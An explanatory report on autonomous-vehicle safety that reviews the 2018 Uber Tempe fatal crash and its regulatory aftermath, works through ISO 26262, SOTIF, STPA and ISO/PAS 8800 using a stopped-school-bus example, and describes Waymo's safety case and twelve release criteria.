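Uber banned phones at the wheel, and every car had a camera pointing at the operator. Supervisors seldom looked at the footage. They could not say how often they had checked it, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Finding that many in occasional checks suggests that phone use was common. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and on the night of the crash she was looking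 down towards her phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

### Nobody had to approve the tests

Uber did not need Arizona's permission to test its vehicles. A 2015 executive order by the governor allowed companies to test automated vehicles without applying, as long as someone could direct the vehicle if necessary. A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, required companies to submit a written statement about safety, but only if they tested with nobody inside. The federal regulator, NHTSA, invited developers to publish a voluntary "safety self-assessment" covering 12 topics, but did not evaluate the results. Uber published its first one nearly eight months after the crash. By late 2019, only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

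The NTSB concluded that states with few or no rules should review a company's safety plan before letting it test. A reviewer who asked how Uber kept its operators attentive might well have discovered that the camera footage was going unused, but would have been less likely to find the rule about previous positions, which was deep in the software. Uber was also testing in San Francisco, and all its Volvos of this model ran the same system. California required a permit for testing, but this had apparently not led Uber to fix the system. The NTSB acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied whether such state rules make testing safer.

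### Foreseeability and hindsight

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote 20 months after the crash that it was "predictable and avoidable". That judgment may reflect hindsight bias, since people who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Before the crash, Uber's engineers faced many possible hazards, and nothing marked this one as the hazard that would kill someone.

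A fair test of foreseeability is whether Uber could have predicted the kind of event, rather than its exact details, from what it knew or could easily have found out before 18 March 2018. By that test, some of Uber's failures were more foreseeable than others.

Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians while the ADS was driving. Its cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Uber needed no special method to see that its software should also expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.

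The operator's inattention was just as foreseeable. Psychologists had shown decades earlier that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails and get worse as it becomes more reliable, a tendency known as automation complacency. In 2017 the NTSB named a driver's inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, involving a car with driver assistance. SAE International's 2015 guidelines for road tests covered the training and oversight of operators. Uber also had its own 18 cases.

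Uber almost certainly foresaw the effects of delaying braking and disabling the Volvo system, because it chose to do both. It had reason to avoid needless hard braking. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB does not link these to false alarms, but needless hard braking could plainly have caused more of them. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in a system under development, but it criticized Uber for removing several safeguards without making sure that the remaining one, the operator, was effective.

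The rule about previous positions is easier to defend on the grounds that its weakness was clear only in hindsight. Engineers knew that the software would sometimes mislabel objects, and they could have found the weakness by asking what happened to the prediction when a label changed. But probably no one would have predicted four seconds of switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". A physical test could have revealed the problem without such a prediction. Uber already had the dummies and could have sent one across the track with a bicycle in front of a car running the ADS.

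The 50,000 trips that Uber had completed without a death were almost worthless as evidence about fatal crashes. The route was 11.2 miles long, so the trips covered about 560,000 miles. At the average American death rate, human drivers would be expected to cause 0.006 deaths over that distance.

The objection is partly right, because a careful analysis in 2017 would have produced a long list of hazards, and nobody can say how high a pedestrian with a bicycle would have ranked. But Uber did not need to rank that hazard correctly, because an attentive operator protects against unlisted hazards as well as listed ones. Uber could have checked whether its operators were attentive by watching the videos it was already recording.

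### What changed at Uber

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people. If the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, a camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor.

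The engineers had also changed the software. It could now predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere, and it kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object. They removed the one-second delay, let the car brake to soften an unavoidable impact, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. They moved their radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the car avoided the collision. The simulation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the engineers knew which crash the software had to avoid.

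Uber corrected all this in nine months, which could count in favour of learning from incidents, but hardly any of the corrections depended on information that only a death could provide. According to Transport Topics, Sumwalt told other developers "You do not have to have the crash first" when discussing safety management systems, which Uber had begun to set up after its crash.

The operator faced most of the legal consequences. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

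### The recommendations

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It made six recommendations after Tempe, and four of them remain open.

| Recipient | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing an ADS on public roads | Declined in 2020; still open |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments, including how companies keep operators attentive | Declined in 2020; still open |
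| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing risk | No closure recorded |
| Arizona | Have experts review applications before granting a permit | No closure recorded |
| Association of state motor vehicle officials | Tell the states about the crash and urge them to require and review applications | Closed as acceptable in December 2020 |
| Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed in April 2024 |

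The last two entries show less progress than they might seem to. The association had to encourage the states to act but could not compel them. Uber had expected its safety management system to take until 2024, but another developer bought its self-driving unit before then. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the date the recommendation to Uber closed but not the reason.

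NHTSA (2020) explained its refusal in a letter to Sumwalt. It wrote that developers had not agreed on how to judge the safety information in the assessments, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement. The NTSB (2021) classified this response as unacceptable, and NHTSA still lists both recommendations as open.

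Even the NTSB accepted that a standard measure of how well an ADS perceives its surroundings would be hard to develop, so NHTSA had a point about the driving software. But a regulator can ask, without such a measure, whether a company has a safety plan, how many people it puts in each car, and who checks that they are watching the road. In 2021 NHTSA started requiring companies to report crashes, but it did not require them to answer questions like these before testing.

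## How a hazard is analysed before deployment: a stopped school bus

The NTSB faulted Uber for poor risk assessment. Engineers have several methods for finding hazards before anyone gets hurt, and one example shows how they differ. In this example, a school bus has stopped on a two-way city street in the United States. Its red lights are flashing and a stop sign has swung out from its left side, so drivers in both directions must stop and wait. A robotaxi comes up behind the bus and drives past it just as a seven-year-old, who has got off on the far side, walks round the front of the bus to cross the street.

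The hazard is a car moving past the stopped bus. This would usually hurt nobody, but the bus hides a small child from a car behind it, so the car may have no time to brake once its sensors detect her. Waymo has had to recall its software over this hazard. The example uses an invented fleet of 3,000 cars, each of which meets two stopped school buses a week during a 36-week school year.

### Grading the hazard under ISO 26262

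ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, dates from 2011, and its current edition from 2018. Engineers who follow it start by listing the ways in which a vehicle could malfunction. They combine each malfunction with a driving situation, then grade the combination on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (high probability), and describes how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation.
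- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), and describes whether the driver could still prevent the harm.

Together the grades determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the most demanding. Below A is "QM", for quality management, which means ordinary quality control is enough. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a shortcut for finding the level by adding up the three numbers. As long as none of the grades is zero, a total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

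A car travelling at 25 mph could kill a seven-year-old, so the severity is S3. The level then depends on the other two grades.

| Exposure | C1 (simple to control) | C2 (most drivers could control it) | C3 (difficult or impossible to control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2 (low) | QM | A | B |
| E3 (medium) | A | B | C |
| E4 (high) | B | C | D |

The engineers attach the level to a safety goal, such as "the vehicle shall not pass a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing". Every technical requirement they derive from the goal inherits the level, which determines how rigorously they must work. At level A, for example, colleagues can check a software design in an informal walkthrough, while higher levels call for formal inspections. Engineers can divide a requirement between two sufficiently independent parts and build each part to a lower level.

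Exposure is harder to grade than severity. The consultancy Kugler Maag stresses that it measures how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where a fault would matter, not how often the fault occurs. Analysts often estimate it as a share of operating time, which they commonly put at 400 hours a year for a private car. If each bus stop lasts 30 seconds, 72 stops a year take up 36 minutes, or 0.15 per cent of 400 hours, which suggests E2 and level B. An analyst who instead counted how often the situation comes up, which is twice a week, might well choose E3 and level C. The standard allows both readings. Measured by share of time, a robotaxi that drives 3,000 hours a year seems less exposed than the private car even if it meets just as many stopped school buses, because it spends only 0.02 per cent of its time near them.

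The whole fleet meets 3,000 × 2 × 36 = 216,000 stopped buses a year, or 1,200 every school day. This total doesn't raise the exposure grade to E4, because ISO 26262 grades exposure per vehicle, even for family cars that sell in the millions. That is defensible, since adding cars to a fleet doesn't make any one of them more dangerous. But it means the ASIL indicates how carefully engineers should build each car, not how many children the fleet will endanger in a year. *Risk Management Core* (2023) makes a related criticism, that ISO 26262 treats the probability of harm only implicitly, through the three grades.

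### Controllability without a driver

ISO 26262 defines controllability by the driver's timely reactions, but a robotaxi has no driver, and its passenger may be blind or may never have learned to drive. The child might jump back or the bus driver might sound the horn, but *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which sets out a method for analysing AI-based driving systems, notes that other road users often have little ability to control such an event. Analysts therefore generally choose C3. In the table, an E2 hazard that would be rated QM if a driver could easily correct the car then rises to level B. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA, likewise found that the same hazard could receive different levels depending on how much of the driving was automated.

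C3 is a cautious rating, but if every hazard gets it, the scale no longer distinguishes between a car that can recover from its own mistakes and one that can't. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring two other properties. "Transferability" is the car's ability to hand over to a fallback system and reach a safe state in time. "Predictability" is how well people nearby can anticipate what the car will do, which matters to a child deciding whether an approaching car will stop.

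The proposal grades transferability from T0, a seamless handover, to T3, no workable fallback, and compares the grade the designers claimed with the one that tests support. Suppose the designers claimed T1 because the car can pull over to the kerb if its main software fails. On a street lined with parked cars it can only stop in its lane, which might earn T2. A gap of one grade would require the company to qualify its claim, test further or keep the car off such streets. The proposal is not part of ISO 26262, and the thresholds for each grade would still have to be calibrated, but it gives engineers something to measure in place of an absent driver's reactions.

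### When nothing has broken

Suppose the cameras, computer and brakes all work, but a delivery van hides the stop arm and the software treats the bus as a parked vehicle. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and Koopman and Widen observe that it implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, under the heading "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

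Analysts applying ISO 21448 look for functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in the system's specification or performance. They pair each one with a triggering condition, a circumstance in which the shortcoming leads to dangerous behaviour.

| Insufficiency | Triggering condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The software relies on seeing the stop arm | A van hides the arm | The car overtakes the bus |
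| Direct sunlight overwhelms the camera | The sun is low behind the flashing lights | The software misses the lights |
| The driving rules do not cover a late signal | The arm swings out when the car is already alongside | The car carries on past the front of the bus |
| The software recognises buses mainly from behind | The bus is facing the car from the opposite lane | The car does not stop |

In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, written for NHTSA, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 to a hypothetical level 3 system for motorways. They kept a hazardous event in the analysis if it could injure someone and was not easy to control, without assigning it an ASIL. For just two manoeuvres, keeping to a lane and changing lanes, they listed 59 possible triggering events from system limits and 22 from foreseeable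 misuse, along with 126 example countermeasures.

Becker and colleagues took some of their ideas from the categories that NHTSA uses to code fatal crashes. One category, erratic driving, led them to consider that a system that follows the car in front when lane markings disappear might be following a car that is swerving. They ran no simulations or physical tests, so nobody knows how well the countermeasures would work. A robotaxi in a city performs many more than two manoeuvres, so a full list would be far longer.

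ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The stop arm is in plain view and the car stops | A van hides the arm, and engineers know the car may drive past |
| **Unknown** | Nobody thought of a bus with a decorated stop arm, but the car stops for it anyway | Nobody has thought of the scenario, and the car would fail in it |

Nobody can give an example from the unknown hazardous area in advance. Engineers try to shrink it through analysis, simulation and driving, and each scenario they find becomes a known hazard. They then change the system or limit its use until the scenario is no longer hazardous. The industry experts Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that the unknown hazardous area would probably never be empty. The scenarios left in it contribute to the residual risk.

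Once engineers know a triggering condition, they can calculate how much it matters by multiplying probabilities, as in the zebra crossing example. Suppose something hides the stop arm in 2 per cent of encounters, and the car drives past one bus in 250 when the arm is hidden and one in 50,000 when it is in view.

| | Encounters a year | Failure rate | Expected violations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
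| Arm hidden | 4,320 | 1 in 250 | 17.3 |
| Arm in view | 211,680 | 1 in 50,000 | 4.2 |
| All | 216,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | About 22 |

At a failure rate of one in 10,000, the fleet would illegally pass a school bus about 22 times a year. If a child were crossing in front of the car in one of every 20 violations, there would be about one such case a year. Four-fifths of the violations come from the 2 per cent of encounters in which the arm is hidden, so the engineers should start with those.

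### STPA and the remote assistant

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that accidents often happen when no component has failed, because components interact in ways nobody planned for. They cite the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose leg sensors produced a false signal as the legs unfolded. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved as expected, but nobody had included this behaviour in the software's requirements.

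STPA has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, here the death or injury of a child, and the hazards that could lead to them. They consider each hazard under worst-case conditions, so they assume that a child is crossing, regardless of how often this happens.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. The company's managers decide where the cars go and which software they run. A remote assistant, an employee who can see through a car's cameras, answers questions when the software cannot resolve a situation. The driving software commands the brakes and steering, and the sensors send it feedback. Each controller, human or machine, acts on a "process model", its current picture of the situation, which may be wrong.

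The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways, shown here for the software's command to stop.

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The software does not stop the car for a bus with its arm out |
| Giving it in the wrong situation | The software brakes hard for an empty parked bus, with a lorry close behind |
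| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car brakes late and comes to rest beyond the front of the bus |
| Ending it too soon or continuing it too long | The car sets off after one child has crossed, while another is still crossing |

Finally, the analysts look for causes. Suppose the car has stopped correctly behind the bus, but the software cannot tell whether the bus is letting children off or has parked. It asks the remote assistant, who replies that the bus has parked, and the car drives on. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, sorts causes into four classes according to where in the control loop the trouble begins. Applied to the assistant, they suggest the following scenarios:

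- The assistant has a clear picture but misjudges it, perhaps because most of the buses that cars ask about really have parked.
- The picture is misleading. The video is two seconds old, or its edge cuts off the stop arm.
- The assistant notices the mistake and tells the car to wait, but the connection drops before the correction arrives.
- The instruction to wait arrives, but the car moves off anyway because its software treats a long delay as permission to go.

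Each scenario needs a different remedy, such as better training, a wider camera view, an expiry time on every answer, or a rule that the car stays stopped when it loses contact. The company might also bar assistants from releasing a car whose own software detects an extended stop arm.

The analysis continues past "if unsure, ask a human" because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list unsafe commands even where a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work when needed. Uber's operator in Tempe was a safeguard that failed in this way. Waymo has used STPA alongside older techniques, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes it as important for finding hazards that come from non-obvious interactions between components.

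### What learned perception adds

An engineer can check a brake controller's code against a complete specification, but nobody can write one for what a school bus looks like to a camera, so developers train a neural network on labelled images instead. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, point out that the system's assumptions are then implicit in its architecture and training data. If nearly all the training images show full-size buses from behind, the network may fail to recognise a short bus coming the other way, even though nobody decided to leave such buses out.

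Gaps like this are hard to avoid because each new factor multiplies the number of combinations. Six types of bus, five kinds of light, four kinds of weather, five viewing angles and four degrees of obstruction make 2,400 combinations. At 100 images each, the developer would need 240,000 images. Some combinations rarely occur on real roads, so the developer would have to simulate them and show that the simulated images resemble real ones closely enough.

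Retraining a network to handle roadworks better may also change how it responds to buses, because both tasks use the same weights. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that such fine-tuning makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete. A developer can rerun its stored bus tests on every new version, which will catch many of the failures it already knows how to look for. But the miles the old version drove are no longer direct evidence about the new one.

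*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, 2026) compares standards by whether they address five limitations of neural networks, including poor generalisation to new data and weak robustness. ISO 26262 addresses none of them. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024 to fill this gap. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which has less formal status than a full standard, and it supplements the older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's charge, explains that developers must first work out which parts of a product ISO 26262 still covers and which need the AI rules in ISO/PAS 8800.

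ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a life cycle for AI components, with much more attention to data and development tools than the older standards give. Developers have to derive specific safety requirements for the AI. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they should draw these from:

- what the function has to do, and the safety requirements that engineers have assigned to the AI system;
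- a definition of the input space, meaning the range of conditions the AI will face;
- the safety properties it needs, such as robustness;
- safety analyses of the AI system;
- insufficiencies that come to light during operation.

The last item makes learning from use part of a largely preventive standard. For the school bus, one requirement might be that the vehicle detects an extended stop arm from 60 metres away, on every listed type of bus and in all listed light and weather conditions, with a miss rate no higher than a stated limit.

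Choosing that share is difficult. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the AI component, and that this has not been done for level 3 systems. The translation is hard because the same error rate per image can produce very different risks to the child. Suppose the network misses the stop arm in one image out of ten, and the car takes five images as it approaches. If the misses are independent, the car will miss the arm in all five images only once in 100,000 approaches. If the misses instead occur because a van hides the arm, and it does so in all five images, the car will miss the arm once in every ten approaches, which is 10,000 times as often.

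### What engineers can do about the hazard

Engineers can redesign the software to remove its dependence on the stop arm. The car could, for instance, stop for any stationary school bus unless it can see clearly that the arm is folded and the lights are off. It would sometimes wait behind an empty bus, which would annoy passengers and might lead to a rear-end collision, so the engineers would have to analyse the new behaviour as well.

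More data helps when the network was trained on too few examples. The developer can collect or simulate thousands of partly hidden stop arms and retrain the network on them. Retraining can't make the network detect an arm that is completely hidden, though the network might learn to rely on other clues, such as flashing lights or children waiting at the kerb.

The company can also restrict where and when its cars operate. It might keep them off streets with school bus stops from 7 to 9 in the morning and from 2 to 4 in the afternoon. This is quick and needs no new software in the car, but the company loses business at busy times and its cars will still meet buses on school trips. Ullrich and colleagues describe narrowing a system's scope as one of two basic responses when its assumptions turn out to be false. The other is to change the method so that it can cope with the new conditions.

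A runtime monitor checks the system while it drives. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that compares the output of learned perception with formally specified rules, and presents it as the kind of independent safety mechanism that ISO 26262 requires. One such rule might be that a school bus cannot turn into a lorry from one moment to the next. A similar rule might have flagged the changing labels in the Tempe crash. Other monitors check for sensor data that differs from the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. This would help with an unfamiliar type of bus but probably not with the delivery van, because a van parked in front of a bus is an ordinary sight.

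A monitor is useful only if the car can respond safely when the alarm goes off. Contingency planning deals with that response. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, divide planners into reactive and proactive ones. The terms here describe what a car does within a few seconds of driving, not what a company does before and after deployment. A reactive planner carries on as normal until it detects a problem, then switches to a fallback. A proactive planner prepares for several possible outcomes while the outcome is still uncertain, and follows a path from which the car can respond safely to any of them.

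Suppose the van hides the stop arm until the car is 12 metres from the place where it must stop, and the car takes half a second to react. The stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*,

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking rate.

| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Stops in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Firm (4 metres per second squared) | 21 metres | No |
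| 25 mph | Emergency (8 metres per second squared) | 13 metres | No |
| 15 mph | Firm (4 metres per second squared) | 9 metres | Yes |

A reactive planner that arrives at 25 mph will overshoot even if it brakes as hard as it can. A proactive planner slows to 15 mph as soon as it detects a bus whose arm it cannot see, then either stops or speeds up once the view clears. It slows even if the arm is probably folded, because the arm could still be extended. This adds a few seconds' delay at each such bus.

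Contingency planning works for what Zheng and colleagues call "known unknowns", events of a known form that happen at unpredictable times. For physical hazards, planners can often provide mathematical guarantees. For inputs that the software misinterprets or that were absent from its training, Zheng and colleagues find that developers still rely heavily on testing.

### How many clean trials are enough?

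Suppose the engineers have made their changes and want to show that the car now illegally passes fewer than one in 10,000 stopped buses. A short calculation gives the number of trials they need to run without a failure.

If the car fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the engineers want a car with a failure rate of *p* to have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through without a failure:

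(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. The result is a handy rule:

*n* ≥ 3/*p*

To support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the car fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

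A test fleet of 50 cars that each met two buses a week would need 300 school weeks, or more than eight school years, to meet 30,000 buses. A team that staged 50 encounters a day on a closed track would need 600 days. The full fleet of 3,000 cars would meet that many buses in five weeks, but if the failure rate were one in 10,000, it would illegally pass about three of them, possibly with children crossing. Developers must therefore choose between a long wait for proof in advance and the danger of learning from use. A trained driver at the wheel reduces that danger by stepping in when the car fails, and the engineers can still count the failure.

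The test is also hard to pass. A car twice as good as the target, with a failure rate of one in 20,000, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A car ten times as good has a 74 per cent chance. Developers therefore need a system much safer than the target to be reasonably sure of passing.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real traffic. Passing the same bus on the same corner 30,000 times gives little evidence of how the car would behave on other streets. A simulator can produce 30,000 varied encounters quickly, but an error in how it models sunlight would affect all of them. If the engineers retrain the network halfway through, they can't simply combine the trials from before and after.

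Testing only the encounters with a hidden arm is an efficient way to find faults. If the car fails in one in 250 of these encounters, the engineers would need about 250 trials to see a failure, compared with about 10,000 in ordinary traffic. A run of 750 trials without a failure would be enough to show that the rate was lower than one in 250. But these trials would show little about the other 98 per cent of encounters, in which the arm is in view. To show that the car passes fewer than one bus in 50,000 in those encounters, the engineers would need another 150,000 clean trials. The company has to decide separately, in its safety case and release criteria, whether 22 violations a year, or two, would be acceptable.

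### What the methods miss

All of these analyses depend on people thinking of the right scenarios, and some methods help them do this better than others. Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. But they promote STPA, and their handbook deliberately omits most references, so readers cannot easily use it to check the claim.

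*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) partly supports them. It compared STPA with two older methods. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from the failure of each part. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements than either, but analysts with little or no experience took longer to carry it out, which conflicts with the claim about cost, at least for beginners. The experiment also counted requirements, and having more of them does not necessarily make a car safer.

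STPA does not estimate how likely or how serious a hazard is. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) compares it with the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 and finds that STPA adds the ability to identify hazards that arise without any component failing, while ISO 26262 adds a way to grade them. The study recommends using STPA's results as an input to the ISO 26262 analysis, but warns that this takes expertise in both because they use different terms and assumptions. The combination makes sense for a company with limited time, because engineers using only STPA would have dozens of ways the vehicle could pass a school bus and no grades to help them decide which to fix first. They might never consider the remote assistant if they used only ISO 26262.

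Grading hazards separately can also hide the total risk. Koopman and Widen note that the car industry tends to reduce each hazard until it no longer poses an unreasonable risk by itself. Suppose a robotaxi has 40 hazards, each of which seriously injures someone once every 100 million miles. An engineer might accept any one of them, but together they seriously injure someone once every 2.5 million miles.

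The analysis can also go out of date even if the car doesn't change. Engineers study the buses, laws and habits that exist at the time. A state might later change its rules for divided roads, or children who have seen robotaxis stop every day might start crossing without looking. If a school district fits a new type of stop arm over the summer, the robotaxi company may not learn of it until term begins.

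## How Waymo decides that a software release is safe enough

A hazard analysis can estimate that a fleet will illegally pass 22 school buses a year, but someone has to decide whether that is too many. In the United States, the developer mostly makes that decision, and Waymo has described its process in unusual detail. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company holds a formal review before each major step, such as a safety-relevant software update, a new city or a new type of vehicle.

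### Building a safety case

Waymo's safety case is its argument that the methods and targets used in the review are good enough. A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, lists the topics a case must cover, including towing and recharging as well as driving, but lets the developer decide how to structure the case.

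Waymo's broadest claim is that its driverless ride service poses no unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) divides that risk among three kinds of hazard. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, and operational hazards come from the service around it, such as a malicious stranger getting into a car. Waymo sets acceptance criteria for each kind. In its safety case, it has to show that each criterion is reasonable and use credible evidence to prove that the system meets it.

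Waymo has published this template but not the completed case. The table below fills in one branch with facts from *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022). The claim is that when another road user causes an emergency, Waymo's software avoids collisions and serious injuries at least as well as a sober, attentive driver would.

| | The criterion is reasonable | The software meets it |
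|---|---|---|
| **Argument** | People can reasonably expect a driver to be sober and to watch the road | The software did at least as well as a model of such a driver across groups of related scenarios |
| **Evidence** | In simulations of real fatal crashes, the model driver removed 84 per cent of the risk of serious injury | More than 13,000 simulated scenarios, with about 70 repeated on a test track |
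| **Limitations** | The model simplifies human behaviour, and using it sometimes takes expert judgement | The tests leave out sensor failures and emergencies that the robotaxi itself causes |
| **Rejected alternative** | Requiring the software to beat the model in every single scenario, which is impractical | Testing every combination of conditions, which might take hundreds or thousands of times as many scenarios |

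A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus creates the danger itself, so this branch provides no evidence about that hazard, and other branches have to cover it.

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to gather favourable evidence, often after the design is finished. Favarò and colleagues accept that this criticism may apply to Waymo's format. They added the entries for limitations and rejected alternatives to counter it, so that authors have to write down what could be wrong with their argument.

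Waymo also divides work on the safety case among different people. Certified safety experts who did not develop or run the test methods write the case. The owners of the methods check that it describes their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This should catch some self-deception. It offers less protection against pressure to launch, because all of these people work for Waymo and an author can always choose a weak alternative to reject. The 2023 paper acknowledges that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS".

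### The twelve release criteria

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to a proposed release.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | How it judges readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Hazards in the vehicle, its driving and the service | Analysts estimate the probability and worst plausible severity of each cause. Engineers must reduce risks above a target and verify the resulting requirements. |
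| 2. Cybersecurity | Ways to attack the service | Staff weigh how feasible an attack is against the damage it could do, and deal with or escalate serious weaknesses. |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system does what its written requirements demand | Each requirement has a measurable test. Staff assess the risk of any that has not passed. |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Emergencies that other road users cause | The software needs a minimum score against a model driver in each group of scenarios. |
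| 5. Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity | Staff compare the prediction with an adjusted human benchmark and with earlier releases. |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Staff compare predicted rates with targets, including rates near fast roads and delays to other vehicles. |
| 7. Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | The software needs minimum scores in set scenarios, and must meet target rates for priority rules. |
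| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Experts review notable events and the relevant results from all the other criteria. |
| 9. High severity | Situations that could cause severe injuries | Staff check how many foreseeable situations the tests cover, how often new ones turn up and how the software performs in them. |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs found on the road or in simulation | Staff assume the worst plausible severity, look for the root cause and decide what to do about each bug. |
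| 11. Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Any risk still above "very low" after countermeasures needs review, approval and a deadline. |
| 12. Field safety | Problems in cars already in service | Staff monitor operations continuously and can suspend all or part of the service. |

The school bus example shows why one measure would not be enough. Most illegal passes injure nobody, so they would barely affect the predicted collision rate, and collision avoidance testing does not cover them. The criteria for traffic law, vulnerable road users and high severity should all cover them. For traffic law, Waymo can measure the share of encounters in which the software obeys the law and compare it with a target.

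That target would determine whether 22 violations a year are too many, but the 2025 paper gives no numerical targets for any criterion. Outsiders can therefore see that Waymo measures violations, but not how many it tolerates. Favarò and colleagues point to other Waymo papers on how the company sets some of its targets, and explain that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. That is a fair reason not to propose a limit for the whole industry, but it doesn't explain why Waymo could not publish its own.

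Several of Waymo's release criteria, including system safety and risk management, partly measure whether staff have finished their analyses, and a finished analysis can still miss a hazard.

The predicted collision rate has a different weakness, which is that after retraining, someone has to judge which data from earlier releases are still relevant. The rate combines real events with simulations of what would have happened if, for example, a test driver had not taken over. Some of the data come from earlier releases that Waymo considers similar enough to the new one, which lets the company draw on millions of miles of driving.

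### Who can stop a release

Each test method has an owner, who proposes performance targets and writes a report on every candidate release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and recommends whether to approve the release. Waymo's Safety Board makes the final decision and also approves the targets.

Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before it evaluates a release, which makes it harder to lower a standard after seeing a disappointing result. Outsiders cannot check whether this works, because they see neither the targets nor the results.

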